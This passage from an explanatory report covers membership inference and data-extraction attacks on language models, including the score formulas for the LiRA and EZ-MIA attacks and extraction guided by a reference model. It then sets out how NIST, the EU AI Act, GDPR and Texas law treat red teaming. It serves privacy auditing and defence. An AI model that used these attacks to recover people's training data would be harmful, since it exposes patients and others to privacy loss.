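Some of the original data were not public, so Das and colleagues rebuilt those sets from the published descriptions, which makes some comparisons approximate. The last row is practically a tie, but it shows how hard it is to remove every difference between members and non-members. Its members were papers from February 2023 and its non-members were papers from March, when OpenAI released GPT-4. The March papers were about 25 times as likely to mention GPT-4 or to carry the label of a conference whose deadline fell that month.

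The hospital would make the same mistake if it compared the messages in its training data with messages that arrived a year later. It could identify many of the later messages because they mentioned a medicine released in between, whether or not the chatbot had memorised anything.

Blind classifiers succeed on these test sets, so the sets cannot be used to separate leakage from a difference in date or topic. The published attacks may still have detected some leakage. A valid test needs a random split before training, as in the coin-toss game.

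### The likelihood-ratio attack on larger models

In *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) ran a strong attack using more than 4,000 reference models, which they pretrained with the GPT-2 architecture and between 10 million and about 1 billion parameters. For each experiment, they drew a pool of texts from C4, a public collection of web pages, and trained every model on a random half of the pool. The largest training sets held over 50 million texts, compared with fewer than 100,000 in earlier studies.

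In the main experiment, the researchers imitated ordinary pretraining. They trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common ratio for using computing power efficiently, and showed it each text once. They then attacked each model with LiRA, using 128 reference models.

| Parameters | AUC |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.678 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
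| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

LiRA did better than random guessing on every model, so the attacks that use less compute failed partly because they were weak. But LiRA's AUC never reached 0.7. In a separate test on the 140-million-parameter model, doubling the number of reference models from 256 to 512 improved the AUC by only 0.2%, so spending more compute on the same attack would not have helped much.

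The attack did better when training departed from the usual pattern. A model with 44 million parameters had an AUC of 0.620 after one pass over its training set. When the researchers halved the set and made two passes, the AUC rose to 0.744. For the model with 140 million parameters, it rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. Different training settings and chance probably explain why the 0.573 is lower than the figure in the table. Larger models also leaked more when the researchers trained every size on the same 8.3 million texts. In the table, the larger models were also trained on more text, which may help explain the uneven pattern there.

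Hayes and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound on what weaker attacks could achieve in this setting, but only a guarantee such as differential privacy can give an upper bound on all attacks. Their version of LiRA reduces each text to one average score, which may hide some leakage. JetBrains' *Our Research on Membership Inference Attacks and Preventing Privacy Leaks* describes a study that adapted LiRA to use the words' separate scores and the correlations between them, and found up to 87.5 times as much memorisation. The models Hayes and colleagues attacked were also far smaller than those behind today's leading chatbots, and the results varied unevenly with model size, which makes it hard to extrapolate.

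### Decisions that change when training is repeated

An AUC is an average over many texts, so it doesn't measure the risk to a single text, such as one patient's message. To test how stable LiRA's decisions about individual texts are, Hayes and colleagues trained the 302-million-parameter model 127 times on the same set of about 500,000 texts, changing only the random seed, which sets the order of the texts. LiRA's AUC stayed close to 0.752 across the runs, but many of its decisions about individual texts changed.

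If the attack flags a text in a share p of the 127 models, the chance that two further training runs would lead to different decisions is about:

flip rate = 2p(1 − p)

The flip rate is 0 if the attack always makes the same decision and 0.5 if it flags the text half the time (p = 50%). The researchers called a decision a coin flip if a statistical test could not distinguish p from 50%. With 127 models, that means p was between about 41% and 59%. At a false positive rate of 2%, the decisions for 18.4% of members were coin flips. The flip rate was at least 0.4 for 39.8% of members, which means p was between about 28% and 72%.

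Even at a strict false positive rate of 0.1%, about 15% of the attack's correct flags were for texts on which its decisions behaved like coin flips. The order of the training texts probably explains part of this. In the 140-million-parameter model, texts that came late in training were easier to detect, and the model seemed to have partly forgotten earlier ones. A message could therefore be detectable in one version of a chatbot but not in the next because the software had shuffled the training messages differently.

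Hayes and colleagues conclude that a correct guess about such a text does not show that the attack reliably inferred membership. A flag may still carry some information, because only about 0.03% of non-members had coin-flip decisions at the 2% rate. This suggests that the attack would flag most of the unstable texts much less often if the model had not trained on them.

### Fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning makes the attack easier because the data set is small and the model may see each text several times. If the hospital started from a model that anyone can download, the attacker can also use that original as a reference model and compare the chatbot with it to see what the fine-tuning changed.

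*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) presents EZ-MIA, an attack that compares the probabilities a fine-tuned model and the original model give to the correct next word. It uses only the positions where the fine-tuned model's most likely next word is wrong, because training on the text may still have raised the probability of the correct word there, though not enough to put it first. Where the fine-tuned model is right, the original model has usually given the correct word a high probability too, so the comparison reveals little.

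At each of these positions, the attack calculates how much fine-tuning changed the log-probability of the correct word. It adds up all the increases to get P and all the decreases to get N, and the score is:

EZ = P / N

Suppose the chatbot mispredicts five words of a message, and the changes are +0.8, +0.5, +0.3, −0.2 and −0.2. Then P is 1.6, N is 0.4 and the score is 4. If the chatbot did not train on the message, increases and decreases might roughly balance, giving a score near 1. The attacker flags messages that score above a threshold. The attack requires the full text of the message and the chatbot's word probabilities, which some services do not reveal.

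Ilić and colleagues tested the EZ-MIA attack on 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members from each of several data sets. When they fine-tuned GPT-2 for three passes over Wikipedia articles, EZ-MIA found 66.3% of the members at a false positive rate of 1%, while the best earlier attack they tested found 17.5%. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the figures were 14.0% and 1.8%. An audit with the older attack would have greatly understated the leakage.

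The fine-tuning method mattered even more than the choice of attack. Full fine-tuning can change every parameter of a model, while low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of added ones, which have less room to store details of individual texts. The table shows EZ-MIA's true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1% for models fine-tuned on the same collection of news articles.

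| Model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 82.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion) | 98.6% | 7.7% |
| Llama-2-7B (7 billion) | 99.0% | 17.6% |

LoRA reduced leakage from models of every size, but less for the larger ones. The result for the small GPT-2, unlike that for Llama-2-7B, is close to the 1% that guessing would achieve. On another set of news texts, EZ-MIA found 46.7% of the members after the researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B with LoRA. The hospital would have to test its own chatbot before relying on LoRA to protect its patients.

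If only one in 100 candidates had sent the hospital a message, half of those an attacker flagged would not have sent one, even with a true positive rate of 99.0%. JetBrains, which employs Ilić and colleagues, also notes that there are few known examples of membership inference against language models outside research.

*Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (Nemecek, Yun and colleagues, 2025) found much less leakage from Llemr, a model that other researchers had fine-tuned to answer questions about patients' records. The test used 10,000 question-and-answer pairs from the model's training data and 10,000 from its held-out evaluation data. An attack based on how well the model predicted each answer had an AUC of 0.54. At a false positive rate of 1%, it identified 1.46% of the training pairs, which is 146 correct flags for every 100 false ones.

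The researchers also tested a more realistic attacker, who knows roughly what a record says but not its exact words. They had ChatGPT rephrase each pair and averaged the model's scores for the new versions. The AUC was 0.54 and the true positive rate was 1.59%, almost the same as before, so the weak signal did not depend on having the exact text.

These results are only mildly reassuring for hospitals. Nemecek and colleagues used no reference models, even though they had the version of Llemr from before fine-tuning. In tests by Ilić and colleagues, EZ-MIA's average AUC was 0.25 higher than that of the simple attack based on prediction error. Llemr may leak little, or a better attack might find much more. Nemecek and colleagues also scored each pair separately, although an attacker with several pairs about one patient could combine the evidence.

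A fine-tuned model can at least be tested properly, because whoever trains it knows which data were used for fine-tuning. Zhu, Chen and colleagues' *PrivAuditor*, which tests several methods of adapting language models, drew members and non-members from the same data sets. It also used data sets released after the original models, which reduced the chance that a model had already seen a supposed non-member in pretraining.

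### Data extraction as a rival measure

Some researchers, including VaultGemma's developers, measure leakage by data extraction. In the usual test, the model is given the beginning of a training text and continues it with the most likely word at each step. Only an exact match with the original counts as a success. The result is easy to understand because each success is a passage that an attacker could read.

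Extraction and membership inference can give different results because extraction depends on how probable a text is, while membership inference depends on how much training changed that probability. Suppose that training a hospital's chatbot on a patient's message raises the probability of the message's second half from 10⁻⁴⁴ to 10⁻⁴⁰. A good membership attack might detect this ten-thousandfold increase, but the chatbot would still practically never write the message. The chatbot might also complete the hospital's standard greeting perfectly after training on thousands of messages that contain it, but this would not show that any particular message was in the training data.

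Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between membership inference and extraction in their 140-million-parameter model. They took the 1,000 texts that LiRA rated most likely to be in the training data, 713 of which were. For each text, they gave the model the first 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50. The highest probability was about 0.7%, and most were below 10⁻⁴³. An extraction test would therefore have found almost nothing, even though LiRA had some success against the same model.

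Exact-match tests can also miss text that an attacker could recover with a little more effort. Chen and Shokri, in *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization*, count how many of the next n tokens the model would get wrong if it always had the correct text up to that point. Suppose the model ranks the correct digit first at nine positions of a ten-digit telephone number and second at the other. An exact-match test would record a failure, but an attacker who tried the model's second choice at each position in turn, and let the model complete the rest, would find the number within ten guesses.

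They found that about 90% of training sequences were only partly memorised in this sense. Their attack uses membership inference during extraction. At each step it favours the token whose probability is unusually high compared with the probability a reference model gives it, rather than the most likely token. It recovered some passages of ten tokens in which the standard method would have got one or two tokens wrong.

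A model can predict many ordinary words in a text it has never seen, and a count of wrong tokens does not separate those words from memorised ones. The 90% therefore does not mean that a model has stored parts of nearly all its training texts. Chen and Shokri also gave the model more than 100 tokens of the original text to start from, which few attackers would have. The count is most informative for strings that nobody could guess, such as telephone numbers.

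### Why the attack cannot prove what a developer used

An author or a newspaper may want to convince a court that a company trained a model on their work. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that membership inference cannot prove this for a commercial model such as ChatGPT. The accuser would have to show that the attack has a low false positive rate, meaning that it would rarely flag the work if the company had trained the model without it. Measuring that rate directly would require retraining the model many times without the work. Outsiders do not have the rest of the training data or the company's methods, and they could not afford the computing power.

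An attack's false positive rate on other texts that the model did not train on can differ from its rate on the text in question. Zhang and colleagues show this with an invented case. Suppose that a model trained without a certain article has a 50% chance of predicting it well, because of randomness in training, but never predicts any of the comparison articles well. An attack that flags well-predicted articles as training data will have a measured false positive rate of 0%, while its real rate for the article in question is 50%.

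Comparison articles published after the model's training also differ in date, as in WikiMIA. An accuser could instead compare articles from just before and just after the date the company says it stopped collecting data, but the proof would then cover only a few weeks of articles. The stated date may also be inaccurate, or the company may have last visited that newspaper's website a year earlier.

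An author might instead compare the probabilities a model assigns to the published text and to unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues object that publication changes the rest of the web. They imagine that J.K. Rowling chose her hero's name at random and could equally have called him Leo Osborne. A model trained on encyclopaedia articles and reviews, but not on any Harry Potter book, would still assign a higher probability to the published version than to the same book about Leo Osborne. The attack would then wrongly indicate that the developer had trained the model on the book.

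Zhang and colleagues recommend three kinds of evidence that avoid this problem:

- **Random canaries.** The owner picks a random string from a large set and hides it in a web page before publishing the page. If the model did not train on the string, the chance that it ranks among the k most likely of N possible strings is at most k/N. If the hospital chose one code out of 10,000 and the model ranked it in the top ten, the false positive rate would be at most 0.1%.
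- **Watermarks.** The owner uses a secret random key to favour certain words slightly throughout a text. A statistical test can then look for traces of the key in what the model writes.
- **Extraction.** The owner gets the model to reproduce a long and unusual passage from a short prompt. The false positive rate is very low if many other continuations would have been just as plausible.

A canary works only if nobody copies it or writes about it, so it should look like meaningless text. Canaries and watermarks must also be in place before the company collects the data, so they are useless for work that is already online. Extraction works for older texts, but only if the model has memorised them, and it may not show where the company found them, because a model can learn a newspaper article from a site that copied it.

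Zhang and colleagues still accept membership inference for testing privacy defences and for auditing differential privacy. In both cases the tester controls the training data and can measure the false positive rate. They also accept it as a filter in extraction attacks, such as the one on GPT-2, because a mistake there wastes some effort but doesn't lead to a false accusation.

### False positives among similar records

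A membership inference attack can have a low false positive rate across a whole data set but a high rate among records that resemble a training record. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, tested this on image classifiers. They took images that an attack had correctly identified as training data and gathered similar images that the model had not trained on. The attack's false positive rate on the similar images was up to several thousand times its rate on the full data set.

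At the hospital, an attack might wrongly flag ten out of 10,000 non-member messages, a rate of 0.1%. If all ten came from a group of 20 messages about the same rare disease, the rate within that group would be 50%. A flag on a message about that disease would be much weaker evidence of membership than the overall rate implies.

Rezaei and Liu imagine the consequences in court. An auditor presents a list of images that a company supposedly used without permission, along with the attack's low false positive rate. The company responds with new images of the same kind, which it cannot have used, and the attack flags many of those too. Rezaei and Liu compare this with DNA evidence, for which experts calculate the chance of a coincidental match within the relevant ethnic group.

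Their highest figures may exaggerate the problem for natural records. Some of the similar images came from another public collection, but the researchers generated or altered others so that the model would process them like members of the training set. They also did not test language models. Near-copies are common in text, so language models likely have the same problem, but its size could be quite different.

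Rezaei and Liu suggest that membership inference attacks are better at detecting that a model trained on some record from a group of similar records than at identifying which one. Whether this protects anyone depends on whose records are in the group. If a group of similar messages to a hospital all come from one patient, an attacker who flags the wrong message still learns that the patient wrote to the hospital. If they come from many patients with the same disease, the attacker may name someone who never wrote to the hospital.

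### Where the attack is useful

Membership inference can usefully measure leakage from the hospital's own fine-tuning. The hospital can leave out a random half of its messages and fine-tune several versions with different random seeds. It can then test whether LoRA or fewer passes over the data would reduce leakage, as long as it also checks that the chatbot's answers remain equally good. To train on more of its messages, it could leave out only a small random sample, but it would then measure very low false positive rates less precisely. It should also report the false positive rate separately for groups such as patients with rare diseases, and use extraction to check for telephone numbers and other details that would be harmful on their own if leaked.

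The hospital cannot run the same test on the pretrained model it started from, because it does not know what the developer trained on. The developer can run it if it set aside a random sample of texts before training. An AUC near 0.5 from a strong attack would then be fair evidence that the model reveals little about a typical text that appeared once in its training data. It would be weaker evidence about a text that appears on hundreds of websites, because repeated exposure made the models in Hayes and colleagues' experiments easier to attack.

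A patient who suspects that a company trained a model on her posts to a support forum is in the weakest position to prove it. She cannot retrain the model without her posts, and a high score from a membership inference attack might only mean that other people on the forum wrote similar things. Unless she hid a random string in her posts before the company collected them, her best evidence would be the model reproducing a long passage that only she had written.

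## What the NIST framework and the law ask organisations to test

Under NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), an organisation tests its AI system for the risks it has identified, but chooses the tests itself. The hospital could follow the framework with a thorough red-team exercise and a strong membership inference audit, or with weak versions of both. Some laws also give attack tests legal weight but set few standards for them.

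### The four functions

NIST published the framework in January 2023 for voluntary use by organisations of any size and in any sector. *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides risk management into four functions (Govern, Map, Measure and Manage) and lists numbered outcomes under each. Organisations may select from these outcomes, which NIST does not intend as a checklist. They may also work through the functions in any order, though NIST expects most to start with Map after setting up Govern.

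Govern covers policies, responsibilities and culture. Before anyone attacks the hospital's chatbot, executives would take responsibility for decisions about its risks (Govern 2.3) and put practices in place for testing and for sharing information about incidents (Govern 4.3). Because the chatbot is built on another company's model, the hospital would also need a policy on risks from suppliers (Govern 6.1).

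Map establishes what the system is for and what could go wrong. The staff would write down who will use the chatbot (Map 1.1) and how much risk the hospital will tolerate (Map 1.5). They would also estimate the likelihood and magnitude of each impact from sources such as expected use, similar systems and public incident reports (Map 5.1). These estimates would cover how many people are likely to seek dangerous advice and how much harm it would do to a patient who followed it. An attack success rate of 15% includes neither, so the hospital cannot use Measure alone to turn that rate into an estimate of risk.

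The attacks belong to Measure, along with monitoring after release. In Manage, the executives decide whether to go ahead (Manage 1.1) and whether to mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept each major risk (Manage 1.3). They also make sure that somebody can switch the chatbot off if it behaves badly (Manage 2.4). If the red team finds a risk that nobody had listed, such as the chatbot quoting adult doses to parents who ask about a child, the staff would return to Map, add the risk and plan a new test.

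### The Measure items that apply to attack tests

Six of the outcomes under Measure bear directly on red teaming and membership inference.

| Item | What NIST asks for | What the hospital might do |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Choose metrics, starting with the most significant risks, and document risks that "will not – or cannot – be measured" | Test for dangerous advice before rudeness, and record that it cannot measure how many patients will follow bad advice |
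| 1.3 | Involve independent assessors, internal experts who were not front-line developers, or both | Use pharmacists and security staff who did not build the chatbot |
| 2.5 | Demonstrate that the system is valid and reliable, and document how far this generalises | Record that all the test messages were in English |
| 2.7 | Evaluate and document security and resilience | Run a red-team exercise |
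| 2.10 | Examine and document privacy risk | Run membership inference and extraction attacks |
| 2.13 | Evaluate and document how well the metrics and test processes work | Check the judge against a pharmacist's verdicts |

An organisation can satisfy items 2.7 and 2.10 even if its test results are bad. If an audit showed that an attacker could identify half the patients in the training data, the hospital would satisfy 2.10 by writing this down. Under the framework's Manage function, it would also have to decide what to do about the leak, but it could choose to accept the risk. NIST is stricter about safety. Under Measure 2.6, an organisation demonstrates that its system is safe and that the remaining risk is within its tolerance.

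Measure 1.3 allows the hospital to rely entirely on its own staff. Spring and Bawa's *AI Red Teaming*, written for another US agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines red teaming more narrowly, as evaluation by a third party. The hospital's pharmacists could satisfy Measure 1.3 without counting as a red team under that definition.

Item 2.13 matters most for whether a reported number is valid. The hospital could do everything in item 2.7 with a judge that only checks for refusal phrases, and it would find the judge's errors only by testing the judge.

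### Actions in the Generative AI Profile

In July 2024 NIST published a companion for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and other content. Its full title begins like that of the framework itself, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), but it is better known as the Generative AI Profile or NIST AI 600-1. It lists 12 risks and suggests numbered actions for dealing with them. Two of these actions name membership inference:

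- **MS-2.7-007**, under security, calls for red teaming to assess resistance to several kinds of attack. They include prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into text that the system reads, as well as data poisoning, membership inference and model extraction.
- **MS-2.10-001**, under privacy, calls for red teaming to assess whether a system outputs training data, exposes people to membership inference, or reveals confidential or personal information.

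NIST therefore treats membership inference as part of red teaming, although testing for it usually takes different people from those who send hostile messages to a chatbot. To measure membership inference, someone must have randomly held some messages out of training, and the team must be able to do the statistics. A hospital that bought "red teaming" from a supplier could easily get only the hostile-message test.

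The hospital could also miss both actions if its privacy officer searched the Profile for actions labelled Data Privacy. NIST labels each action with the risks it addresses, and Data Privacy is one of the 12 risks, but neither action has that label. MS-2.10-001 is instead labelled Human-AI Configuration, Information Integrity and Intellectual Property.

Several other actions address weaknesses that researchers have found in published tests:

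- Document the instructions given to red teamers (MS-2.8-002). Feffer and colleagues found that a change of instructions can alter the attack success rate.
- Verify that the testers were not directly involved in developing the same model (MS-1.3-003).
- Avoid extrapolating from narrow, unsystematic or anecdotal assessments (MS-2.5-001).
- Verify that fine-tuning has not weakened safety and security controls (MS-2.7-008). The hospital cannot rely on the red-team results of the company that supplied its original model, because the hospital has since changed the model.
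- Build measurement error models for metrics used before release (MS-2.13-001). The formula that corrects an attack success rate for a judge's false positives and missed failures is a simple example.
- Repeat adversarial tests regularly (MS-4.2-001).

An organisation that did all this would produce much better evidence than Kaur found in nine reports by AI companies.

### What the texts leave open

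Neither the framework nor these actions set a maximum attack success rate, a minimum number of trials or a required strength of attack. The table shows how two hospitals could both do what the security and privacy items describe but test differently. The membership inference figures come from experiments by Ilić and colleagues on a fine-tuned GPT-2, at a false positive rate of 1%.

| Choice | Weak test | Strong test |
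|---|---|---|
| Independent trials without a failure | 10, so the failure rate could be as high as 26% | 3,000, so the upper bound is 0.1% |
| Membership inference attack | An older attack, which finds 17.5% of the training texts | EZ-MIA, which finds 66.3% |
| Time for each tester | One hour | Several days |
| Stated risk tolerance | "Low" | Fewer than one dangerous answer in 100,000 messages |

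If the weak hospital took items 2.5 and 2.13 seriously, it would struggle to defend its tests. But the framework is voluntary, and NIST does not inspect organisations' answers.

NIST's Playbook, an online companion to the framework, is more specific. *Framing the Risk Management Framework* (Winters and Fergusson, 2023) lists the actions the Playbook suggests under Measure, which include reporting confidence intervals, recording how long an attacker takes to bypass a defence, and documenting differences between the test setting and real use. Another is to record metrics that the testers considered but did not use, which would make it harder for the hospital to try five membership inference attacks and report only the least successful. The Playbook also suggests comparing safety test results with the organisation's risk tolerance, but the organisation still has to choose that tolerance.

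President Biden's executive order of October 2023 asked NIST to go further and develop "rigorous standards for extensive red-team testing", as quoted in Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red-teaming for Generative AI* (2024). NIST says the work that followed included the ARIA programme, draft guidance on the misuse of powerful models, and Dioptra, free software that measures how certain attacks degrade a system's performance. These give testers advice and tools, but they do not specify how much effort a red team must make. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

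### Later NIST documents

NIST's later publications give more detail on how to run and analyse tests. The first, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, announced a draft called AI 800-2 in January 2026. The draft covers tests that put fixed questions to a model and score the answers automatically, and explains how to choose a benchmark, run it and report the results. NIST acknowledges that such tests cannot meet every evaluation objective and expects to publish guidance on other kinds. The hospital could use the draft to compare several companies' models on the same set of harmful requests, but it would need other guidance for testers who change tactics after each reply.

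AI 800-3, by Keller and colleagues, followed in February 2026 and deals with statistics. It distinguishes performance on a fixed set of questions from performance on similar questions in general. It also separates variation between questions, because some are harder, from variation within a question, because a model may answer it correctly once and wrongly the next time. NIST's announcement, *New Report*, gives an example from two reasoning tasks on which a group of models averaged about 83%. The models were more consistent from one attempt to the next on questions about tables than on questions about logical fallacies, but their performance varied more between the table questions.

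The same distinction would help a red team. Testers could repeat each request and analyse the variation to tell a chatbot that always fails on a few requests from one that occasionally fails on all of them. The second chatbot is more vulnerable to an attacker who keeps trying. The method is harder to apply to a live exercise, where each message depends on the last reply and there may be no fixed requests to repeat.

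NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) introduced a draft called AI 200-2 in August. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The draft sets out a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organisation's objectives. The assessment uses "Events" and "Tools" to collect data on "Blocks", which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. A hospital might treat a red-team exercise and a trial on one ward as two events that both produce data on the safety of medical advice. The method could help it notice if it has no test for a concept it cares about. Comments on the draft closed on 6 October 2026.

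Two more drafts appeared in November 2026, with titles or descriptions that use "SI", for super intelligence, where earlier documents used "AI". NIST's topic page on AI is now titled *Super intelligence* too, although it still lists the AI RMF under its old name. The first draft, in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), is a new edition of NIST's catalogue of attacks and supplies shared terms for future practice guides. It focuses on attacks against agents, according to NIST (2026), and is open for comment until 18 December. The second, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), covers how to measure uplift and is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

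International guidance has a similar gap. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that a network of government institutes from nine countries and the European Union completed its first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in July 2026. The document excludes red-team testing, uplift studies and the interpretation of results. The network chose automated tests because they are likely to be among the first that new outside evaluators run. The document's advice to check automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample also applies to red teaming.

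The framework is also due to change. According to a notice published with NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), the White House told NIST in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. As of December 2026 the revision is still in progress, and organisations are still using version 1.0. The deletions alone would not affect the six Measure items in the table, which mention none of these subjects, but they would affect Govern 3, which concerns diversity in the workforce. NIST may also make changes that the White House did not order.

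### The EU's adversarial testing duty

The European Union's AI Act makes attack tests compulsory for some developers. Under Article 55, a company that provides a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk must evaluate it using state-of-the-art protocols and tools, which includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing to find and reduce systemic risks. The Act presumes that a model can pose such risks if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and models already on the market by then have until August 2027. The Act gave the European Commission power to fine these companies from 2 August 2026, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

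The hospital would almost certainly not have this duty. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training. Fine-tuning on patient messages uses a tiny fraction of that. The company that supplied the model would have to test it for large-scale risks such as help with weapons, but not for advice about blood thinners.

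"State of the art" is a stricter standard than any in the Measure items. A developer that tested a model released in 2026 with only jailbreaks from 2023 would struggle to argue that it had complied. But the Act sets no maximum success rate for attacks, so a regulator would have to judge both the quality of the testing and the developer's response to the results.

A code of practice for general-purpose models gives more detail. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that an appendix to the code's safety and security chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that a result reflects what the testers meant to measure and not a flaw in the test. External validity means that the result holds outside the test. These requirements resemble the conditions Chouldechova and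 colleagues set for comparing attack success rates. Signing the code is voluntary, and a developer can show that it complies with the Act in some other way.

### Attack tests as evidence of anonymity

Membership inference has its clearest legal role in European data protection law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data but not anonymous data, so it does not apply to a model that is itself anonymous, even if the model was trained on personal data. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, explained in Opinion 28/2024 how regulators should assess a developer's claim that its model is anonymous.

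The board concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. It is anonymous only if two probabilities are insignificant: that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training set directly from the model, and that someone could obtain such data through queries, on purpose or by accident. Regulators should consider all the means the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

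Attack tests are one kind of evidence for such a claim. The opinion lists membership inference, attribute inference and the reproduction of training data among the attacks a developer might test. Regulators can consider the scope, frequency, quantity and quality of the tests. But the board cautions, as security researchers do, that resisting known, state-of-the-art attacks is not evidence of resistance to other attacks. The board therefore also looks at how the developer selected and prepared the training data, whether it used techniques such as differential privacy, and what it documented.

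Suppose the hospital is in Ireland and claims that its chatbot is anonymous. An attack that identified two thirds of the training messages with few false positives would be strong evidence against the claim. If an old attack did no better than guessing, that would support the claim only weakly, since a regulator could ask why the hospital had not tried a newer one. A low ε from differentially private fine-tuning would be stronger support, particularly if it protected all of a patient's messages together. Even then, the hospital could not be sure that its claim would be accepted, because the board gives no figure for "insignificant". The GDPR would also still apply to the original messages on the hospital's own computers.

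### The Texas defence

Texas gives red teaming legal weight in a different way. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, bans certain uses of AI, such as developing or deploying a system with intent to encourage people to harm themselves or commit crimes. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $200,000 for a violation that cannot be corrected.

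Under the Texas law, a defendant is not liable if it discovers the violation through testing, including adversarial or red-team testing. It is also not liable if it finds the violation through an internal review and substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's voluntary Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework.

The defence depends on how the company found the violation. The Act does not specify how many attacks a company must try, who must run them or how soon after release they must happen. "Substantially complies" is also hard to apply to the Profile, which consists of suggestions that each organisation adapts to its own needs. A court might have to decide whether a company that ran ten prompts and recorded the results had complied.

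The defence sensibly removes a reason for companies not to look for problems. If a red team's report could be used to convict the company that commissioned it, the company's lawyers might advise against commissioning one. Protection is harder to justify for a company that finds a violation and leaves it in place. The testing defence does not mention correction, although the Act separately gives companies 60 days to correct a violation after the attorney general notifies them.

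The defence would matter little to the hospital in the blood thinner case. Most of the Act's bans require intent, and the hospital does not intend its chatbot to hurt anyone. An injured patient would be more likely to sue for negligence, and the defence covers only actions under the Act. The red team's report could then help either side, since it might show that the hospital had taken care or that it had known about the danger and released the chatbot anyway.

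Regulators can also ask about tests during inspections. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the US, has given its examiners a framework for evaluating banks' use of AI, with sections on testing, privacy and independent challenge (OCC, 2026). A bank with a weak red-team exercise might therefore have to explain it to an examiner, which no company has to do under the AI RMF alone.

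### Whether voluntary guidance is enough

The best argument for flexible guidance is that nobody yet knows which numbers to require. In the Generative AI Profile, NIST describes the science of AI measurement and safety as generally immature. A rule written too early could lock in a bad test. If a regulator in 2024 had required every language model to resist the five standard membership inference attacks of the time, most pretrained models would have passed, although Hayes and colleagues later detected some leakage with a stronger attack. A cap on the attack success rate on AdvBench would have encouraged developers to train their models to refuse its roughly 500 prompts.

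A single threshold would also suit very few systems. A 1% failure rate might be acceptable for a chatbot that gives away the plot of a television series, but not for one that advises on medicines. NIST wrote the framework for every sector and use, so it lets people who know the system set the tolerance.

Critics such as the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group, reply that voluntary guidance gives organisations too little reason to follow it well. In comments on NIST's draft guidance about misuse, EPIC (2024) asked for strong incentives and accountability mechanisms so that developers would "faithfully adopt" the recommended practices. Civil rights and civil society groups were more positive in the *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026). They praised NIST for trying to make evaluations more valid and reproducible, and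 suggested ways to strengthen and expand the work.

Suppose one hospital spends $200,000 on skilled testers and finds 30 serious failures in its chatbot, while another spends $2,000 on a short exercise and finds none. Both can truthfully say they red-teamed their chatbots in line with the AI RMF, but the second has the cleaner report. If customers, insurers or courts give credit simply for having tested, organisations have a financial incentive to choose the weaker test. NIST did not intend this, and item 2.13 is meant to prevent it, but the item works only if organisations evaluate their own tests honestly.

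Spring and Bawa cast some doubt on the claim that the field is too immature for firm expectations. They argue that AI testing belongs within ordinary software testing, which engineers have practised for more than four decades. Their example is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that led to several deaths in the 1980s because of a race condition, a software flaw in which operations happen in the wrong order. Such errors are unpredictable and hard to reproduce, but the US Food and Drug Administration has since updated its approval process for medical devices without waiting until it could predict every software error.

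The comparison works better for some failures than others. Engineers can agree that a machine gave the wrong dose of radiation, but Anthropic's reviewers agreed only moderately on whether an attack on a chatbot had succeeded. Spring and Bawa accept that AI testing needs different tools, and they do not call for compulsory thresholds.

A rule could require disclosure without requiring a particular score, so it would not need a settled threshold. An organisation that wanted credit for red teaming would have to publish its threat model, the number of independent trials, the judge's error rates and the results of a positive control. Readers could then see that the $2,000 exercise was weak. The main drawback is that some details could help attackers, so the organisation might have to show those to an auditor instead.

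### Whether adoption lowers risk

No published study appears to show that organisations that adopt the AI RMF cause less harm than similar organisations that do not. The sources on the framework describe what organisations should do and how NIST consulted people about it, but they do not measure results. This is a serious gap in the case for voluntary guidance, but critics have not shown that compulsory testing would reduce harm either.

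Such a study would be difficult. Organisations that volunteer to use the framework are probably more careful already, so a lower rate of incidents might not be due to the framework. Adoption is also hard to define when organisations can choose which items to follow. Organisations that test and monitor more will also find more of their failures, so they could report more incidents even if they caused fewer.

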